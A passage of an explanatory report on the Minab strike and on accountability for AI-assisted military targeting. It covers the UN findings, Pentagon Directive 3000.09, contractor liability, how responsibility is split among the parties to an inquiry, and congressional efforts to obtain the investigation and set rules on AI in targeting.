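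The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers Minab and a strike at Lamerd on the same day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people.

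The mission's findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The degree of fault matters because an honest mistake, even a careless one, does not usually make someone a war criminal. A state can be responsible for what its forces did without proof that any one person had a guilty mind.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It applies to weapons, and software that passes a ranked list to an officer is not a weapon. A missile that finds its own target may therefore need a special review, while the directive requires none for a tool that proposes hundreds of targets a day.

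Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes an attempt to change this. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive. New or revised guidelines would cover AI-enabled systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons.

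Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this would be a "big change". He thinks a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because it includes many kinds of expert, whereas nobody can really tell how an AI system reached its choice. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight but fears that restrictions would not loosen fast enough as the tools improve.

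Clark's objection applies better to a neural network than to a formula that ranks aircraft by distance and fuel, because staff can inspect the formula line by line. The committee's wording may also be too narrow. The outdated entry for Minab came from a database designed in the 1980s, which a rule limited to the AI components would not cover. To prevent a similar mistake, the guidelines would need to set conditions for the tool's data, such as how recently someone must have checked a fixed site before it can become a target.

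### Who answers for a shared error

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected MSS to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they had this expectation. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of a tool often differs from what its contract provides.

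A gap like this can form without anyone breaking a rule. The data's owner assumes users will read the date, users assume the software checks it, and the supplier delivers what the contract requires. Palantir employs former senior officers who help keep the software running inside Central Command's headquarters in Florida, so the company may have had a chance to learn what users expected.

An inquiry would need different evidence for each of the parties:

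| Party | What it controls | Evidence an inquiry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Whether the entry is current | Every edit with its author and date, and requests to recheck the site |
| Developer | What the software checks and displays | The version in use, known faults, and what training and contracts told users to expect |
| Operator | Nomination and review | When each person opened the file, which sources they consulted, and any objection |
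| Commander | Approval, pace and staffing | The screen at the moment of approval, legal advice, warnings overridden and orders about speed |

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe agency in AI decision-support systems as distributed between people and machines, and note that outsiders can rarely identify a tool's exact role in a particular use of force. Logs would help, but a log showing that a file was open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it. Investigators would also need records of phone calls and chat messages, because people often voice doubts outside the official record. Someone independent should hold a copy of the logs, since the command and the supplier may both be under investigation.

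One party's responsibility for a strike does not reduce another's. A commander who approves a strike despite a warning is fully responsible for that choice, and the agency that left the entry unchanged for a decade still has to explain why. For each party, investigators can ask what it knew, what it could reasonably have done, and whether that would have stopped the strike. Software cannot be held responsible, so responsibility for its errors falls on the people who designed it, tested it or decided to rely on it.

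Holding a supplier liable in an American court would be difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how this test would apply to a commercial service when engineers sometimes write its apps overnight, because there may be no precise specification to compare the apps with.

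### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The Pentagon has been open about the scale of the campaign but not about mistakes. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency about the Minab strike, but the inquiry's report is still unpublished. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, according to Bloomberg.

Some secrecy is reasonable, and Probasco left the workings of MSS out of her study because the system was in operational use. But an enemy would gain little from knowing the total number of mistakes or test trials. The Pentagon has already announced that it struck 13,000 targets, and it could also disclose how many turned out to be wrong.

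Epic Fury supports part of what Stanley has claimed for AI-enabled warfare. He told Congress that the campaign was "proving the power and scope" of it, and at the conference Harper covered in September he spoke of "magic on the battlefield". The headquarters handled hundreds of targets a day for more than five weeks, which shows that its software can manage that volume. It doesn't show that the targets were right, because a tool that processed wrong entries just as smoothly would have produced the same totals.

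Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the military to use these tools more widely, but they acknowledge that classification limits their analysis. They cite news stories and Central Command's statements for the role of MSS in Epic Fury. Even researchers with direct access to the system therefore depend on official claims about its results in combat.

### What Congress has asked for

Democrats in Congress have written to ask for most of the missing information. The House members who wrote on 12 March gave the Pentagon until 20 March to answer. In addition to their questions about the school, they asked whether AI had helped make legal determinations and at what point a person reviewed its work. Representative Scholten requested a briefing on any role AI-enabled targeting played in the school strike. A letter from the Office of Senator Peters (2026) raised the removal of senior military lawyers.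 Their removal could weaken legal advice to commanders, but it doesn't show that any targeting cell worked without a lawyer.

ProPublica reported that ten Democrats sent 20 more questions with a 9 July deadline and asked why the department had not cooperated with an inspector general's inquiry. On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to demand the complete, unredacted Minab investigation within a week (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also wanted an unclassified version, a briefing and a plan of specific corrective actions.

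The Pentagon can ignore a letter from minority-party members more easily than a condition on its funding. The Senate's version of the defence bill would withhold much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he submits unredacted civilian-harm investigations, including the one on Minab, AP reported. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include firm limits in the final text in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

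By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence authorization bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time. Lawmakers were still negotiating on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026), so none of these provisions was yet law.

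If the travel condition survives, lawmakers may finally receive the Minab investigation, but one strike can't show how often the tool is wrong. To find that out, Congress would have to require regular counts of nominations, overrides, cancelled strikes and confirmed mistakes. The department could publish the totals and send the details in a classified annex.
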